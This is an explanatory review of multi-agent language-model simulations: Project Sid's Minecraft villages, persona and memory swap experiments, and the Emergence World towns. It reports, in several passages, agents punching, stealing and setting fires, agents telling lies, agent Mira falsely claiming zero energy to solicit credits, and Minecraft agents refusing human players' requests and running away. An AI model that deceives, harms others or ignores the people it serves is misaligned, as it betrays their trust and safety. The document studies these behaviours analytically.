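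The largest test of agents that start with no personality used a task that rewards specialization. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth. Groups of people solve the game by settling into complementary roles. Riedl ran 200 groups in each condition. Without personas, the differences between agents were random noise and temporary drift. Persona prompts made the differences stable, and adding an instruction to think about what the others might do made them larger. Agents built on three other large models also differed more with these prompts than without them. But the agents in this game had no neighbours and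 exchanged no messages, so they lacked the contact that seems to have mattered on the grid.

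## Project Sid: jobs, taxes and religion in Minecraft

Unlike Riedl's agents, those in *Project Sid* could see what others in their group were doing. Groups of thirty agents with the same written description divided a village's work among themselves within 20 minutes. Altera, a startup led by the neuroscientist Robert Yang, ran these simulations in 2024 in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools, farm and build. The agents ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Altera also gave some groups a tax law, lobbyists or a religion, which could in principle have split them into factions.

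| Experiment | Agents | Length | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 50 | over 4 hours | not stated |
| Jobs | 30 | 20 minutes | 3 per condition |
| Taxes | 29 | 20 minutes | 4 per condition |
| Religion and memes | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 |

A day in Minecraft lasts 20 minutes, so the job and tax experiments each covered one game day.

### How PIANO works

Altera wanted agents that could react to a monster or a human player immediately, even while planning. Its architecture, PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), therefore runs ten modules at the same time and at different speeds. Many modules call the language model with different prompts, such as one for talking and one for setting goals, while fast reflexes use small neural networks. All the modules read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state.

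Modules that run in parallel can produce conflicting behavior. In Altera's example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby replies "Sure thing!" through her talking module, but her action module has independently selected exploring, and Bob tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. To prevent this, PIANO routes decisions through a single module called the cognitive controller. The controller receives only the information that passes through a bottleneck and selects an intention, which the harness sends to the speech and movement modules. Abby's answer and her next action then follow from the same decision. The designers control what gets through the bottleneck, and Altera notes that always letting social information through can make agents very sociable.

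That information comes from a social-awareness module, which builds a profile of every other agent, including its apparent goals and feelings. In one test, a chef had limited food and four hungry characters around him, only some of whom liked him. Over six runs, he gave food mainly to those he thought valued him most.

Altera then gave 50 agents distinct personalities and let them mix freely. A language model used each agent's written traits to rate how likeable it was, and the other agents' summaries of it to rate how much they liked it. For agents that at least five others had got to know, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.81. Each extra point of written likeability raised the others' opinion by 0.37 points, compared with 0.16 points without the social modules. Introverted agents attracted fewer connections, some agents disliked each other, and affection was not always mutual.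 The agents formed these opinions during the run, but largely in response to the personalities Altera had assigned.

### Thirty villagers with one description

For the job experiment, Altera removed differences in personality by giving all 30 agents the same two traits. They preferred to work alone, and they let others know what they were doing. Their shared community goal was to survive together and create an efficient village. Their memories already contained the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest, a cave full of ores and the town hall.

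The harness prompted the model to reconsider each agent's social goal every 5 to 10 seconds, or about 120 to 240 times in a run. The prompt contained the agent's traits, the community goal, the agent's current social goal and a summary of what everyone else was doing. The model returned a one-sentence goal, such as focusing on farming to give the village a stable food supply. The agent used this goal to form intentions, which other modules turned into actions in the game.

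After each run, GPT-4o inferred the agents' roles from sets of five successive goals. It found farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most agents kept their roles. When Altera removed the social-awareness module, the roles became much more alike and did not last.

A plausible explanation is that agents with the same model, description and goal tend to choose the same role, such as farming. But if the prompt also shows that ten agents are farming and nobody is standing guard, guarding becomes the more useful choice. This would also fit the lack of stable differences among Riedl's agents without personas.

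Altera set up two more kinds of village, changing only the community goal. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the village meant to become a military society, and curators and collectors only in the one meant to become artistic. These roles probably came from what the model had learned about armies and museums. Takata and colleagues had seen something similar when they changed the word "bar" to "library".

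The roles also matched what agents did in the game. Artists picked flowers, farmers gathered seeds and prepared the land, fishers made rods and boats, and guards and builders made fences. Agents in other roles rarely performed most of these actions. This is better evidence of differentiation than a personality test, because the agents acted differently as well as describing themselves differently. But Altera adjusted the counts to make rare actions as visible as common ones, so an action can look exclusive to fishers even if only one fisher ever did it.

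### How much the roles prove

The prompt made lasting roles more likely by telling each agent to keep its current goal unless it had none or had already accomplished it. An agent can never quite finish ensuring a stable food supply, so a farmer had little reason to stop farming. In Altera's examples of persistent roles, the same goal appears five times in almost the same words. GPT-4o also labelled overlapping sets of goals, so successive labels depended on much of the same text.

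These features can't easily explain the effect of the social-awareness module. If the agents without it had the same instruction to keep their goals, that instruction was not enough to give them lasting roles. GPT-4o also used the same method to label both groups. So knowing what others were doing seems to have mattered. Altera's stronger claim, that roles should emerge through interaction and experience, lacks an important control, because Altera reports no runs in which agents received an invented list of their neighbours' activities. If such a list produced the same roles, the conversations and relationships behind the real list would matter much less.

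Other parts of the setup may have influenced which jobs appeared. The list of village sites suggested farming, herding, forestry and mining, and a preference for working alone may have steered agents away from jobs others were already doing. The prompt also told agents that they could not build and should not choose to be builders. Altera still lists builders among the roles, so either some agents ignored the instruction or GPT-4o mislabelled them.

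The role labels are uncertain because, as Altera acknowledges, some goals fit more than one role. One "engineer" wanted to develop advanced farming techniques and could equally have been labeled a farmer. Such labels can raise the entropy of the roles, just as splitting farmers into wheat and beet farmers would. In a village with 15 farmers and 15 miners, calling five of the farmers engineers raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 1.46 bits.

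*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers on simulations with language models. Fifteen relied only on subjective judgements of whether the results were believable, and in the worst cases the model judged itself. Altera did better by comparing agents' roles with their actions. But it used GPT-4o to label goals that GPT-4o had probably written, and its three runs of one game day were too short to show how long an agent would remain a farmer.

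In a more recent Minecraft run, described in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single objective of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, and let them decide how to share the work. Ten minutes in, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour in the chat. Another, auratian, replied with a different plan within a minute. The roles soon settled: gyldenia gathered food and supplies, bulicame looked for diamonds underground, janesick made tools, and auratian prepared a portal to the next part of the game. They defeated the dragon after 27 hours, or about 81 game days.

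The agents divided the work throughout, but their jobs changed with the task. In the final stage, gyldenia destroyed six of the ten crystals that kept healing the dragon, a job that had little to do with gathering food. Faldor and colleagues describe a single run and don't measure how consistently each agent kept to a role. Still, the run shows that four agents on one model can divide up a long task by agreement, without a designer assigning the jobs.

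### A tax and three lobbyists

A tax might give agents more reason to oppose each other than a division of labour does. Altera gave 25 agents different occupations and a constitution that required them to pay 20% of their inventory into community chests. Every two minutes they received a signal and had 20 seconds to pay. Three other agents tried to influence public opinion, and one more managed the vote from a remote location.

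Five minutes into the run, the agents commented on the constitution. The election manager turned their comments into amendments, the 25 taxpayers voted, and everyone received the revised constitution at the ten-minute mark. The run included five tax collections before the change and five after.

In one run with anti-tax influencers, the agents voted to lower the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from about 20% to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. Altera ran each version four times. It also ran controls in which the constitution stayed fixed regardless of the agents' opinions, and payments stayed constant. The influencers changed what agents said and how they voted, but the agents kept paying the old rate until the law changed.

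In another control, Altera removed the social, goal and grounding modules, and payments rose after the vote no matter which side the influencers were on. Altera concludes that agents need these modules to influence one another. Because Altera removed all three at once, the result doesn't show how much social awareness contributed.

Nobody had the job of punishing agents that didn't pay taxes. Altera left out police because they would have complicated the experiment. In an interview for *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* (Mitchell, 2025), Yang attributed the agents' obedience to the language model, which gives them the common sense that they should follow laws. If he is right, all the taxpayers shared this disposition from the start, despite their different occupations.

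Altera planted the disagreement over taxes, including the suggested rates, in the influencers' prompts, so the new tax rate did not originate with the voters. The prompt for Thorin, one of the anti-tax influencers, described 20% as far too high and suggested around 5–10%. The prompt for a pro-tax influencer called for at least 25%. The other agents' willingness to adopt these figures emerged during the run.

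Each run had either three anti-tax influencers or three pro-tax influencers, so the two sides never competed to persuade the same taxpayers. The experiment shows that a few agents with a fixed opinion can persuade others on the same model, but it doesn't show how two rival factions would affect each other.

### Twenty priests and six towns

Altera's largest analysed run had 500 agents, with 33 in each of six towns and the other 302 in the countryside. A language model generated random personalities for all but 20 of them. One agent, Nona, for example, was laid-back and avoided work. Altera made the other 20, all in the town of Meadowbrook, priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Their prompts described them as determined to convert as many people as possible.

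Altera counted an agent as a direct convert once it used "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it mentioned only "pasta" or "spaghetti". The number of converts was still growing after two hours, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts travelled. But an agent's status could only move up, so the total could never fall. An agent that said it had no interest in becoming a Pastafarian would have counted as a direct convert. The figures measure how far talk about the religion spread, but not how many agents held the belief or acted on it.

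The towns also developed different topics of conversation, which Altera calls memes. Agents in Woodhaven often discussed environmental projects, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. Topics became popular at different times in different towns, and rural agents produced fewer per head. Nobody assigned these topics to the towns, so they are better candidates for emergent group differences than the religion.

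Even so, one run isn't enough to distinguish a local culture from chance. In a town of 33 agents with random personalities, a few who happened to like pranks might have produced much of the talk about pranks. Every agent also started with a memory that Woodhaven was in a forest, which could have suggested environmental themes. Altera would need to run the same towns several times, preferably assigning the residents to different towns each time, to find out whether the topics came from the places, the personalities or the conversations.

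The method for finding memes was also fairly loose. A language model summarized the agents' goals, and Altera searched for keywords taken from those summaries. The list of memes includes "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", which Altera describes as an error pattern of relying too much on particular resources. Some of the apparent shared culture may have been agents on the same model getting stuck in the same way.

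### The thousand-agent civilization

Press coverage described a much larger experiment. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* described 1,000 agents left to their own devices. According to BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, they had days to build an entire society. Altera encouraged this impression when it wrote of "even thousands of agents" in its launch statement, Altera's *What is Project Sid?*

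Altera ran more than 1,000 agents at once, but they overloaded the Minecraft server and some occasionally stopped responding. It therefore based its analysis of religion and memes on the 500-agent run. The evidence for spontaneous jobs comes from villages of 30 agents, and none of the group experiments ran for days.

Some accounts also credited the agents with things the designers had written. OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own* said that agents developed personality traits and specialist roles after a nudge from text prompts, with no further human input. With the reservations above, this fairly describes the job experiment, but not the priests or the tax influencers. Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?* repeated another popular story from Altera's launch video, in which a priest became the most active trader by bribing people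 to convert. *Project Sid* contains no data on trade or bribery that would show how common this was.

Yang recounted that Altera's chief technology officer once entered a simulation and found torches all over the ground. Some agents had failed to find certain villagers and reported them lost, so the mayor decided to organize a search party. The mayor's son, a recent convert to Pastafarianism, combined the search with a religious event and persuaded others to plant torches to guide the lost villagers home. Nobody had scripted the torches, but Altera had told one agent to run the town and another to spread the religion. Yang also told Mitchell that repeated runs turn out "pretty different", so the anecdote shows what can happen in such a town, but not how often.

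### Divisions without reported fights

Altera reports no fights between groups in any of these experiments. In the torch story, religion and town government, the two institutions most likely to compete for the agents' attention, organized an event together. But the experiments were designed in ways that gave groups little reason to fight. The military village had strategists but no rival village, and the 500-agent world had only one planted religion. Yang also said that Altera prompted its agents to be pro-social.

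Another possible reason, from Altera's discussion of limitations, is that its agents lacked robust innate drives such as survival, curiosity and community, which it considers necessary for real social development. Yang said the agents didn't fear death, and they could also come back to life. The closest thing to a drive that he described was boredom. A number rose until something interesting happened, and if it got too high, the cognitive controller received the message "You feel bored". An agent that isn't worried about dying has less reason to take a neighbour's food, so the lack of reported fighting is weak evidence about agents with more to lose. Agents had more to lose in *Emergence World*, a later platform where a vote could permanently delete one of them.

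Most of the failures Altera described were problems of coordination. Agents that focused on their own goals acquired better tools faster but did badly on tasks that required them to adapt to others. In one scenario, a queen gave tasks to managers, who passed them on to workers, and a single failure to communicate could lead the whole group away from its goal. According to BBC Science Focus, groups also got stuck in loops of polite agreement, and the company had to add mechanisms to break the loops. But some agents refused requests from human players, said they wanted to do their own thing, and ran away.

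In a later experiment for Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), fifty agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to build a thriving civilization in Minecraft. Twenty-two of the 34 deaths came during the first night. Agents that died lost only the gear they were carrying, but the colony became more cautious and spent the following nights crowded into shelters. Food was scarce, and the agents set up a ration ledger, written rules and permits. An agent called Ines kept the ledger and decided who could take a fish from a chest. Another agent, Ada, became leader because her name came first in the agent directory, and her messages and plans directed much of the colony's work.

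## Swapping personas and memories in a repeated fifty-agent world

Ada became leader of the Minecraft colony in a single run, which can't show whether she would lead again. Alisch and colleagues ran one world of fifty agents ten times to see which relationships would re-form. They also swapped personas and memories between agents, the most direct test so far of whether agents differ because of their written descriptions or their experiences. Each kind of swap moved an agent's test results a little over halfway toward the other agent's. The two influences are hard to separate, however, because an agent's persona affects what it writes in its memory.

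### Ten runs from the same start

All fifty agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with downloadable weights. Alisch and colleagues ran it on their own hardware because companies can update the models they host without notice, and a change partway through the ten runs would have looked like random variation. The personas came from Nemotron-Personas, a collection of fictional Americans designed to match real population statistics.

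The agents had no task and could communicate only through three platforms. The plaza was a public feed like X, the wire carried private messages, and the parlor offered group workspaces like those in Slack. An agent woke when it received a notification or after 30 minutes without activity. It could then read, reply, post, write to its memory, or stop.

Every run began with the same personas and empty memories. The runs differed only because of random sampling and its effect on when the agents took their turns. Each run lasted at least 65 hours, and the ten runs totaled about 700 hours.

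Agents tested inside the running world would have remembered the questions, so the harness tested copies instead. At eleven scheduled times, it saved every agent's persona, memory, conversation history and settings, rebuilt a copy of each agent outside the world, and gave the copy a battery of tasks. Alisch and colleagues computed 105 measures of personality and behaviour from these tasks. The original agents carried on with no record of the test.

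### Which pairs came back

In the first hours, almost every agent was in contact with many others. By hour 65, the connected part of the network had shrunk to a few pairs. Alisch and colleagues counted two agents as in contact during an hour if one of them messaged, mentioned or read the other. They called a pair sustained after seven consecutive hours of contact.

Most contacts ended quickly. From one hour to the next, a pair that was in contact but not yet sustained fell silent 56.5% of the time and became sustained 4.2% of the time. Sustained pairs stayed in contact 81.4% of the time, and silent pairs resumed contact 1.4% of the time. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each world became sustained, which gave each agent about three sustained partners.

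Some pairs will re-form by luck. If every pair had the same 6.6% chance of becoming sustained in each world, the expected number of pairs that did so in at least four worlds would be:

1,225 × P(at least 4 successes in 10 tries at 0.066 each) ≈ 3.5

The actual number was 23. But this comparison doesn't account for sociability. Two agents that each have many partners in every world will often end up together by chance. For a stricter baseline, Alisch and colleagues took two sustained pairs, A–B and C–D, and swapped partners to make A–D and C–B. They repeated this many times, which shuffled the partners but kept the number of partners each agent had the same.

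| Sustained in at least | Actual pairs | Expected after shuffling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 world | 544 | 549.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 worlds | 174 | 188.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 worlds | 56 | 53.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 worlds | 23 | 12.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 worlds | 6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The excess comes from a few pairs that became sustained in many more worlds than sociability can explain, including one that did so in at least seven. Of the 544 pairs that ever became sustained, 370 did so in only one world. That is about 37 per world, so a little under half of the friendships in a typical run formed only in that run. The result also held when Alisch and colleagues required anywhere from five to ten hours of contact, but not when they required only four.

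The general shape of the network was more repeatable than the individual friendships. Of 37 measures, such as how often pairs became sustained or how clustered the network was, 32 were stable across the ten worlds, meaning that their standard deviation was less than 0.71 times their mean. That standard is lenient, but most measures were far below the limit, with a typical standard deviation of 17% of the mean. The five unstable measures included some of whether agents preferred partners similar to themselves. Their averages were close to zero, so even small variations were large by comparison.

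No other setup has shown an excess of repeated pairs. Ten worlds running on Meta's Llama 4 Scout produced no pair sustained in four or more worlds, although about two were expected from shuffling alone. An effect as large as the one with Qwen would have produced nearly four. Alisch and colleagues also tried three other collections of personas and found no excess, but they ran only five worlds with each, too few to detect the original effect reliably. With two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, agents stayed in touch with an average of 39 and 23 of the 49 others, so there were few selective friendships to compare. The software that runs the worlds is proprietary, which makes the experiment harder for others to repeat.

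### What predicted a lasting pair

Agents with similar personalities were not noticeably more likely to pair up. The distance between two agents' questionnaire results had no detectable effect, and similarity between their persona texts had only a weak one. In experiments where agents choose partners from a list of described candidates, by contrast, they strongly prefer those like themselves. Alisch and colleagues think the list explains the difference, because it shows agents the candidates' attributes when they choose.

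What two agents expressed in their first two hours of contact better predicted whether they would become a sustained pair. Alisch and colleagues ran the agents' messages through two other language models and compared the models' internal activity with patterns for 11 emotions and 241 traits. In some pairs, both agents departed strongly from the group average in the same direction, for example by being unusually affectionate. These pairs became sustained at 1.24 times the usual rate when judged by emotions and 1.30 times when judged by traits. For pairs that departed in different directions, the rate fell as low as 0.69 times the usual for emotions and 0.59 times for traits.

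Personas still had some influence on this. An agent's personality results at the start predicted its average expression of 199 of the 241 traits, though only 2 of the 11 emotions. But expression in the first meeting mattered more than these averages, which had no additional effect once the first meeting was taken into account.

Message counts were an even better predictor. Alisch and colleagues trained statistical models on nine worlds and tested them on the tenth, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Persona similarity scored 0.55 and expression scored 0.65. A model based on how much the two agents wrote to each other and how active they already were scored 0.75. Adding expression to the message counts barely improved the predictions. Agents that express similar things may write to each other more and stay together for that reason, but the experiment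 doesn't establish this.

### Giving one agent another's memory

For the swaps, Alisch and colleagues ran a separate world that included a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. Its test results were about 14 standard deviations outside the rest of the group, so any shift toward those results was easy to detect.

They first took a saved copy of an ordinary agent, kept its persona prompt, and replaced its memory with the authoritarian agent's memory from the same point in the run. The copy then took the tests. For the opposite swap, they combined the authoritarian persona prompt with an ordinary agent's memory. They did this with twenty ordinary agents, at about ten points in the run for each, leaving out the very start because all memories were empty then.

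The numbers below are average distances from the centre of the ordinary agents' test results. A distance of 1 is the farthest the unmodified authoritarian agent ever got from that centre.

| Persona | Memory | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

The share of the distance that each swap covers is:

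Memory: (0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187) ≈ 59%

Persona: (0.567 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187) ≈ 53%

Alisch and colleagues round both to about 60%. Memory moved the agent further in 15 of the 20 pairs. The average difference of 0.037 was statistically significant but small, so it gives little reason to call memory the stronger influence in general. All 20 pairs used the same authoritarian donor, world and model. A donor with a milder persona or a more eventful history could produce a different balance.

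### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

The two shares add up to 112% because the effect of each swap depends on whether the other has already been made. If an ordinary agent receives the authoritarian memory first, the memory covers 59% of the distance and the persona covers the remaining 41%. If it receives the persona first, the persona covers 53% and the memory covers the remaining 47%. Adding 59% and 53% therefore counts some of the same movement twice.

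When distance is measured in many dimensions, the shares from two influences can also add up to more than 100% even if the influences don't overlap at all. Suppose the authoritarian memory moves an agent 3 units east and the authoritarian persona moves it 4 units north. Together they move it 5 units from where it started. The memory's 3 units are 60% of that distance and the persona's 4 units are 80%, for a total of 140%. The persona and the memory could similarly affect partly different measures among the 105, so the 112% total doesn't measure how strongly the two depend on each other.

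The persona and the memory do depend on each other, because the persona influences what the agent records. Alisch and colleagues suggest that an anxious agent would probably record being ignored, while an agent focused on its tasks might not. Similarly, the authoritarian agent's memory contains the events it chose to record, in its own words. Giving this memory to another agent also transfers some of the persona's influence, so experience alone can't account for the full 59%. A cleaner test would give an agent memories recorded in different worlds by agents with the same persona as its own.

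Memory can also change a persona if the harness allows it. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MicroVerse*, gave 25 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 a fixed original description and a current one that they could revise after reflecting on their memories. Revisions were rare. In the condition with the most frequent reflection, five of the 25 agents changed their description within 40 steps. Some changes stayed close to the original character. Drusa, who began ruthless, added the rule "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power." The prompt showed both descriptions side by side, which may have implied that the two should differ.

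### Swaps inside the running world

An agent may behave differently among other agents than it does in tests with set tasks outside the world. Alisch and colleagues therefore swapped the contents of some agents in the authoritarian agent's world and restarted it from where it had ended. This time they moved the conversation history together with the memory.

By then the authoritarian agent had stopped using the platforms. An ordinary agent that received its memory and history also took no actions there for 24 hours, although it kept its own persona and would otherwise have taken 49. When the authoritarian agent received the ordinary agent's memory and history, it took only four actions. Inactivity transferred much more completely than activity did, perhaps because a model that reads a long record of doing nothing tends to continue it.

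A swap between two active agents is more informative. Leonard's lasting partner was Mary Taylor, and Jacquelynn's was Lakesha Steele. Without the swap, Jacquelynn's account would have sent 53 messages to particular agents in a day, all of them to Lakesha. With Leonard's memory and history, it sent 1,148, of which 37% went to Leonard's former partners and 10% to Lakesha. Mary would have sent 574 messages to Leonard's account, but after the swap she sent it none and sent 30 to Jacquelynn's.

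The agent on Leonard's account, now with Jacquelynn's memory, still wrote only to Mary. The account still followed Mary, so the platform kept delivering her posts. Whom an agent wrote to therefore depended partly on its follow list, which was part of neither its persona nor its memory.

Alisch and colleagues averaged the results across all the accounts they changed. In the table below, 0 means an account behaved as it would have without the swap, 1 means it behaved like the donor, and negative numbers mean it moved away from the donor.

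| Behaviour | Memory and history swapped | Persona swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Use of direct messages or public posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Reasoning written before acting | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Traits expressed | 0.53 | −0.05 |

Memory and history had much more influence than the persona on everything except the amount of activity. The persona seems to have affected wording, since accounts given a new memory and history still phrased their messages more like themselves than like the donor. These averages come from only four accounts in the first column and two in the second. The history includes the agent's own recent reasoning, which gives the model a direct example to continue, so the advantage over the persona may come more from the history than from the stored memory.

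A history can also fail to maintain a persona. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an assistant called Paul, whose harness supplied the persona only at the start of a session and then left it out while keeping the conversation. When the last exchange before a person wrote was an automated check, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, often by speaking of Paul as somebody else. It had no failures in 20 sessions with the persona in every prompt. It also made no such slips in 20 sessions where it had just had a conversation with a person that was rich in references to the persona. So the history's content matters, and an automated check contains little about Paul. Alisch and colleagues always left some persona in place, which may also have made their agents steadier.

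### Why other studies rank the two differently

On Moltbook, a live social network for AI agents, persona affected the length of agents' posts and comments far more than rules or memory did. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents there for a week. Four agents with different persona files, all on Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged between 9 and 261 words per post or comment. Four others shared the default persona but had different rules, and two of them lost their memory after every session. These four averaged between 66 and 93 words.

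Much of this contrast comes from the design. The agent that averaged nine words had instructions to speak rarely, so its persona prescribed the behavior being measured. Wilson and colleagues also switched memory on or off, whereas Alisch and colleagues exchanged one agent's memory for another's. With one agent per condition, the effect of memory is hard to tell from chance. Among the agents told to check every action carefully, the one without memory visited 11 forums and the one with memory visited 4. Among the agents free to act on their own judgement, the one without memory visited 5 and the one with memory visited 8.

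How much of the variation a persona explains also depends on what else varies. In *Stable Personas* (2026), personas accounted for about 90% of the variation in personality scores, and differences between repeated conversations for about 7%. Those conversations were independent, so the agents had no long histories that could also affect their scores. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) placed ten personas in three games with the same underlying structure but different stories. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the persona did. A persona can therefore explain most of the variation in one experiment and little in another, even if the model follows it equally well in both.

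Some experiments supply memories without a persona. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HEART-Bench*, created 1,000 memories for each of 11 invented characters and had models choose which of four options each character would take in a given situation. Without memories, all 16 models stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. With them, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 64.9%, and adding the written persona raised this to 77.7%. The model that Alisch and colleagues used improved only from 26% to 39%. Memories from the wrong character pushed accuracy below chance, which fits the finding that an agent with another agent's memory becomes more like that agent. But a language model had written the memories from the characters' profiles, so the memories also conveyed the persona.

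In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini agents take part in either a simulated social network or a simulated economy, then take a test of cognitive biases with their memories intact. Agents from the social network favoured immediate rewards and their own group more than agents with fresh memories did. Agents from the economy became more attached to things they already owned and less sensitive to losses.

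Memories can also affect actions that they are irrelevant to. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents that could operate other software memories of personal preferences, such as impatience or a concern about cost. In professional tasks where the preferences did not apply, the agents chose worse settings in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. With neutral memories, they did so in 5% to 12% of cases.

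In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case of the same persona with different memories. They left thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours, each alone on its own copy of a simulated island. All had the same persona file, which described them as curious and easily bored, and none had a task. Every hour the harness restored the island and cleared the conversation, so only the files an agent had written carried over.

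Eight agents learned to climb to the island's highest point. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time arranging blocks into pictures, such as a butterfly and a sailboat. It was also the only agent with no notes in its memory on a technique that combined jumping with moving. When Cloos and colleagues deleted the notes on a technique, agents got worse at the task that required it, and when they deleted a false belief, performance improved. The agents never met, so agents with the same persona can develop different skills and habits without interacting.

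## Emergence World: towns populated by a single model

Cloos and colleagues gave their island agents the same model and the same persona, so only their memories could make them differ. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at the company Emergence AI kept the agents' roles the same and changed the model. They ran five copies of a simulated town, each with the same ten residents, for up to 15 days in the spring of 2026. Four of the towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Everyone survived in two of the single-model towns, and everyone died in the other two. The Claude town had no crimes, while the Gemini town had several hundred, but the Claude agents told the most lies that Emergence AI could verify.

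### Energy, credits and votes

The town has about 40 locations and follows New York's time and weather. Agents can read real news and search the internet. They act through more than 120 tools, which are commands for things like walking somewhere, sending a message or publishing a blog post. Some tools work only in certain places. For example, agents can use research tools only at the library.

Each agent has three kinds of memory. The harness automatically records events in an episodic memory, which the agent can search. The agent also keeps a diary, where it periodically summarizes its experiences. The third memory is a record of its relationships with other agents. This record tracks trust and recent contact, and the agent can label each of the others with one of 20 terms, such as collaborator, best friend or rival.

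An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it has to go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits. Agents earn more in a regular contest where they present their recent achievements, with evidence such as a blog post or a code log, and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give each other credits.

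Agents can propose laws, which pass with the support of 70% of all agents. The proposer's support counts automatically, so a proposal in a town of ten needs six more votes. A background agent that isn't a resident then carries out the decision, which can include deleting a resident or creating a new one.

Three tools let agents commit crimes. Agents could punch another agent, set fire to a building, which made it unusable for four hours, or steal all of a victim's credits, up to ten, which could leave the victim unable to pay for a recharge. The rules forbade all three acts, and the tools' descriptions called them illegal or criminal, but the software didn't block them. Emergence AI included the tools to create moral dilemmas.

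The instructions were ambiguous about violence. Agents had a need for "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, next to a reminder that violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Some roles also encouraged conflict. Anchor was nominally a conflict mediator, but its role description called for "productive conflict" and mentioned physical confrontations as a means. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was instructed to take what it could. The prompts alone therefore made some violence likely, and they explain it more easily than they explain the absence of crime in the Claude town.

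### Two towns survived and two died out

The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's announcement of *Emergence World*. The vote counts for the Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini towns come from *Five Worlds, Five Fates* (Tyl, 2026), which takes them from the company's charts.

| | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 |
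| Proposals | 58 | 26 | 10 | 2 |
| Votes cast | 332 | 161 | 35 | 0 |
| Votes in favour | 98% | 73% | 80% | none cast |
| Articles added to the constitution | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Blog and billboard posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 |
| Buildings visited by at least 3 agents | 88% | 94% | 65% | 24% |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, a rule that public research claims must be testable, and a system of reputation scores. They later added 32 articles to the constitution. Their prompt included an instruction not to vote for everything, but 98% of their 332 votes were in favor, a pattern Emergence AI calls a rubber stamp. Only about seven votes in the whole run were against.

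The voting rule may have hidden some disagreement. A proposal passed automatically once six agents had voted for it, and the town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so about three residents typically didn't vote. Some of them may have been opposed but arrived too late or stayed away. But if even one resident had regularly voted against proposals, there would almost certainly have been more than seven votes against.

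The Claude agents also used only five of the 20 relationship labels, compared with nine in the Gemini town. This makes their social life look more uniform than it probably was. *Emergence World* also reports Simpson's D, the chance that two relationships picked at random have different labels:

D = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of relationships with a given label. D was 0.65 in the Claude town and 0.68 in the Gemini town, so by this measure their relationships were almost equally varied. The extra labels in the Gemini town must have been fairly rare.

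In the Gemini town, crime rose throughout the 15 days. The town also had the densest network, with 43 of 90 possible relationships, compared with about 32 in the Claude town. The total is 90 because Mira's label for Flora and Flora's label for Mira count separately. The labels include "rival", so a dense network isn't necessarily friendly. Emergence AI describes the town as a "shared hallucination" because the agents sustained elaborate stories that had no basis in the town's records.

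Violence began in the Grok town within hours. Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora, the resource strategist, threatened Anchor with a remark about tax evaders and then stole its credits. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day, and all ten were dead within four days.

Agents can die only by running out of energy or by losing a vote on their deletion, so none of them were beaten to death. Thefts may have left some without the credits to recharge, and fires may have kept others out of their homes. But at least one agent, Mira, had enough credits to recharge and didn't. It held about 15 credits while it told the others that its energy was at 0% and asked each of them for one credit.

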